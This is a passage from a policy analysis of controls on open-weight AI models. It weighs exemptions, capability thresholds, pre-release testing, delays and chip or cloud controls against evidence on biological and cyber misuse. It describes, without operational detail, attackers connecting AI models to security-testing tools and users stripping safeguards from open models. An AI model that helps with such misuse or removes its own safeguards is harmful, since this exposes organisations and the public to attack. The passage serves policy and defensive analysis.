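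The evidence on biology is much thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. MacCarthy mentions a researcher who got an answer about making a dangerous virus from a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed, but that answer may also have been confident and still useless in a laboratory.

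No government seems to have published a test of whether a leading open-weight model gives accurate help with biological weapons. An exemption for published weights could do the most harm in biology, where officials also have the least public evidence for setting a threshold.

### What attackers have used

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety. By late 2026 there was evidence of misuse, but not of catastrophic misuse.

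On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers take software that security teams built to test their own organisations' defences and connect it to an AI model that plans and carries out the attack. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without permission.

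The agency did not publish how many attackers used open weights and how many used resold access. The split matters for policy because removing the exemption for published weights would not stop the resellers, whose customers are already misusing models that a developer could in principle monitor and cut off.

The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability that had been out of reach before. AI made the attacks quicker, cheaper and more thorough, but also noisy and easy to detect, at least for now. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks therefore show that a model well behind the frontier is enough to do damage when many organisations neglect basic security, not that criminals had obtained anything like Mythos.

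Defenders were using AI as well. Three weeks earlier, NCSC officials had pointed out that big software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate. But David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable.

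### Keeping the exemption

The simplest option is to leave published weights alone and work on defence. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. It also recommends dropping export controls that don't work and focusing on the companies that provide access to models, which are often best placed to act. This fits the NCSC's findings fairly well, since those companies could look for both stolen accounts and suspicious use of rented computers.

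In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues more ambitiously that restricting access moves the risk elsewhere. Most countries can't train a leading model, and only 30 have public cloud centres with the processors AI needs. Gomes expects that without access to open weights, some users would turn to unofficial copies, some would depend more on foreign clouds, and others would choose suppliers outside Western rules. Governments would then see less of what people were doing with AI.

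The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 percent knew or suspected that staff were using AI tools their employer had banned. These examples show that people evade chip controls and workplace bans, but not how much misuse of AI weights would continue if nobody could download the newest ones. Smuggling also costs money and takes time, so a control that smugglers sometimes evade can still slow the spread of a capability.

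Gomes objects only to restriction "without governed alternatives". If a government subsidised access to a monitored cloud, Gomes expects that more users would stay where someone could audit them, though users trying to avoid oversight would not.

Under a broad exemption, a government that wants independence has little reason to change its approach, because it can download each new model, adapt it and keep it. But its hospitals and ministries also have to defend themselves against anyone else who downloads the same model and uses it to attack them. In October, attackers broke into systems at the European Commission, which funds the development of open models. They reportedly used one of the AI hacking tools that the NCSC describes, but the underlying model is not publicly known.

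### A limit based on capability

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when credible evidence shows they can control the risks. Under this tiered approach, weaker models would stay open and more dangerous ones would get a narrower release. They point out that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An article in Just Security also argues for judging each model separately. It says a blanket export control would make developers check every user's identity, which would end open access while doing little to prevent domestic misuse.

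The threshold would have to measure ability directly, because computing power is now a poor guide to it. If officials blocked the release of any model that could complete the simulated network attack at least half the time, the rule would stop the two best closed models, which succeeded six and seven times in ten. It would seem to allow K3, which succeeded once in ten.

Ten attempts are too few for such a decision. If a model succeeds once in ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from under 1 percent to about 44 percent, using the standard 95 percent confidence interval. With six successes, the range is about 26 to 88 percent. Officials would need many more attempts, and each takes up to 100 million tokens. They would also have to decide how much supporting software to give the model, since better software might raise its score. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate what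 open models can do.

If the United States alone adopted a threshold, ministries that wanted more capable open weights would turn to China. If China adopted the threshold too, ministries would keep the last model they were allowed to download and look for another way to get a better one.

A private copy of the weights could make a ministry independent without giving the public access to them. The rule could therefore let developers send a restricted model to governments that agreed to store it securely, much as the 2025 American rule did for companies in favoured countries. This would remove the best sovereignty argument for publishing the most dangerous models. It would also create dozens of new places from which someone could steal the weights, and governments left off the approved list would have as much reason as before to want publication.

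### Testing and delay before release

A milder rule would let developers publish any model, provided they told the government beforehand and gave it time to test the model. Moonshot's release of K3 was close to a trial of this rule, because the company offered the model online for eleven days before publishing the weights. AISI and CAISI completed a preliminary assessment in the first week, but the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and they had no power to delay the release.

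MacCarthy's proposed ban on models that fail a safety test would give officials that power. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) applies the same principle to Chinese developers. He argues that requiring them to pass a test before entering the American market would also give Washington leverage in talks with Beijing about AI risks.

Because users can strip out an open model's safeguards, officials should test what the model can do without them. A dangerous model would then fail even if it had been trained to refuse harmful requests. CAISI had not tested GLM-5.2 this way, since it left in place the refusals that Z.ai had trained into the model. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply to the objection that removable safeguards make testing pointless, which is that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because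 only a closed-model developer can respond to abuse after release.

Governments that want independence would probably welcome the test results. A ministry that installs a Chinese model on its own servers has good reason to ask what the model can do and how easily outsiders can manipulate it. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models did. These governments would be much less happy about a US veto, especially after June. Joint testing by several countries and a rule that lets a developer publish if officials miss their deadline could reduce their objections. But a veto over Chinese weights would still need Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing has not linked its proposed licences to any safety test.

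Officials could instead postpone publication for a fixed period. AISI describes the capability lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models, and a delay would give them more of it. A few extra months would matter little to a ministry that uses the model to translate documents or answer citizens' letters, but one that needed it for cyber defence would want it at once, so it would ask to be among the first recipients.

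Competition limits how much time a delay can buy. Suppose an American company could publish a model four months after the best closed one, and a Chinese company could publish an equally good one after six. If Washington held back the American model for three months, it would come out in month seven. Defenders would gain two extra months instead of three, because the Chinese model would arrive in month six. For the month after that, every government that wanted such a model would have to choose the Chinese one. (The figures are invented, but the problem exists whenever the delay is longer than the competitor's lag.)

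Extra months also help only if defenders use them well. Most of the attacks the NCSC described exploited weaknesses that organisations had left open for far too long.

### Controlling computers instead

Governments can also restrict the computers that train and run models, rather than the weights. Khawam's case for controls at selected points is strongest for models like K3, which few people can run without renting computers.

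People who favour this approach disagree about which points matter. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, says policymakers overrate controls on chips and should focus more on cloud services, APIs, identity checks and monitoring. Such measures could hinder the attackers the NCSC warns about, including those who buy access from resellers. A government that wanted independence would respond by running models on its own machines, which would increase its demand for chips.

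In November Washington tightened its chip controls with the rule on computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States can be exempt.

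The rule does not restrict published weights, so an attacker in Europe can still download and run K3. It could have a much greater effect on governments' independence from American suppliers. A Brazilian ministry can download K3 freely, but it now needs a licence from Washington to get the advanced American chips to run it on its own premises. An American cloud company may be able to bring the same chips into Brazil without one. The rule therefore favours the dependence that many governments want to escape. Those five governments could accept that dependence, buy Chinese chips where they are good enough, or choose smaller models that run on the hardware they have.

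Tech Policy Press has published a more general warning that, under broad export controls, companies may move their work to countries with looser rules, officials may lose track of where models go, and allies who find American policy unpredictable may start to develop AI without the United States.

Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, go further and reject the whole policy of denial, calling it a fallacy that the United States can secure most of the economic benefits of AI by keeping its best models from rivals. But a control that fails to secure those benefits can still prevent harm. Keeping a hacking tool from criminals for six months, for example, would benefit hospitals even if China's AI industry caught up. Graylin and Rosenwasser also reject the idea that the United States can't afford to regulate AI at home because China won't. Their argument therefore counts against using export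 controls to stay ahead, but it is compatible with safety tests on American models, including open ones.

Gomes proposes putting the safeguards into AI chips. Developers could publish weights freely, while the chips would record large training runs and limit unverified work. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system. This could deal with large-scale misuse without anyone deciding in advance who may hold which model.

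Governments that want open weights because they fear an American kill switch would distrust a chip that can limit what they run. They would want a share of control over the international body, and firm guarantees that no single country could use the mechanism against them. Even if they agreed, the safeguards would arrive slowly, because the accelerators already in data centres don't have them and can keep running published models for years.
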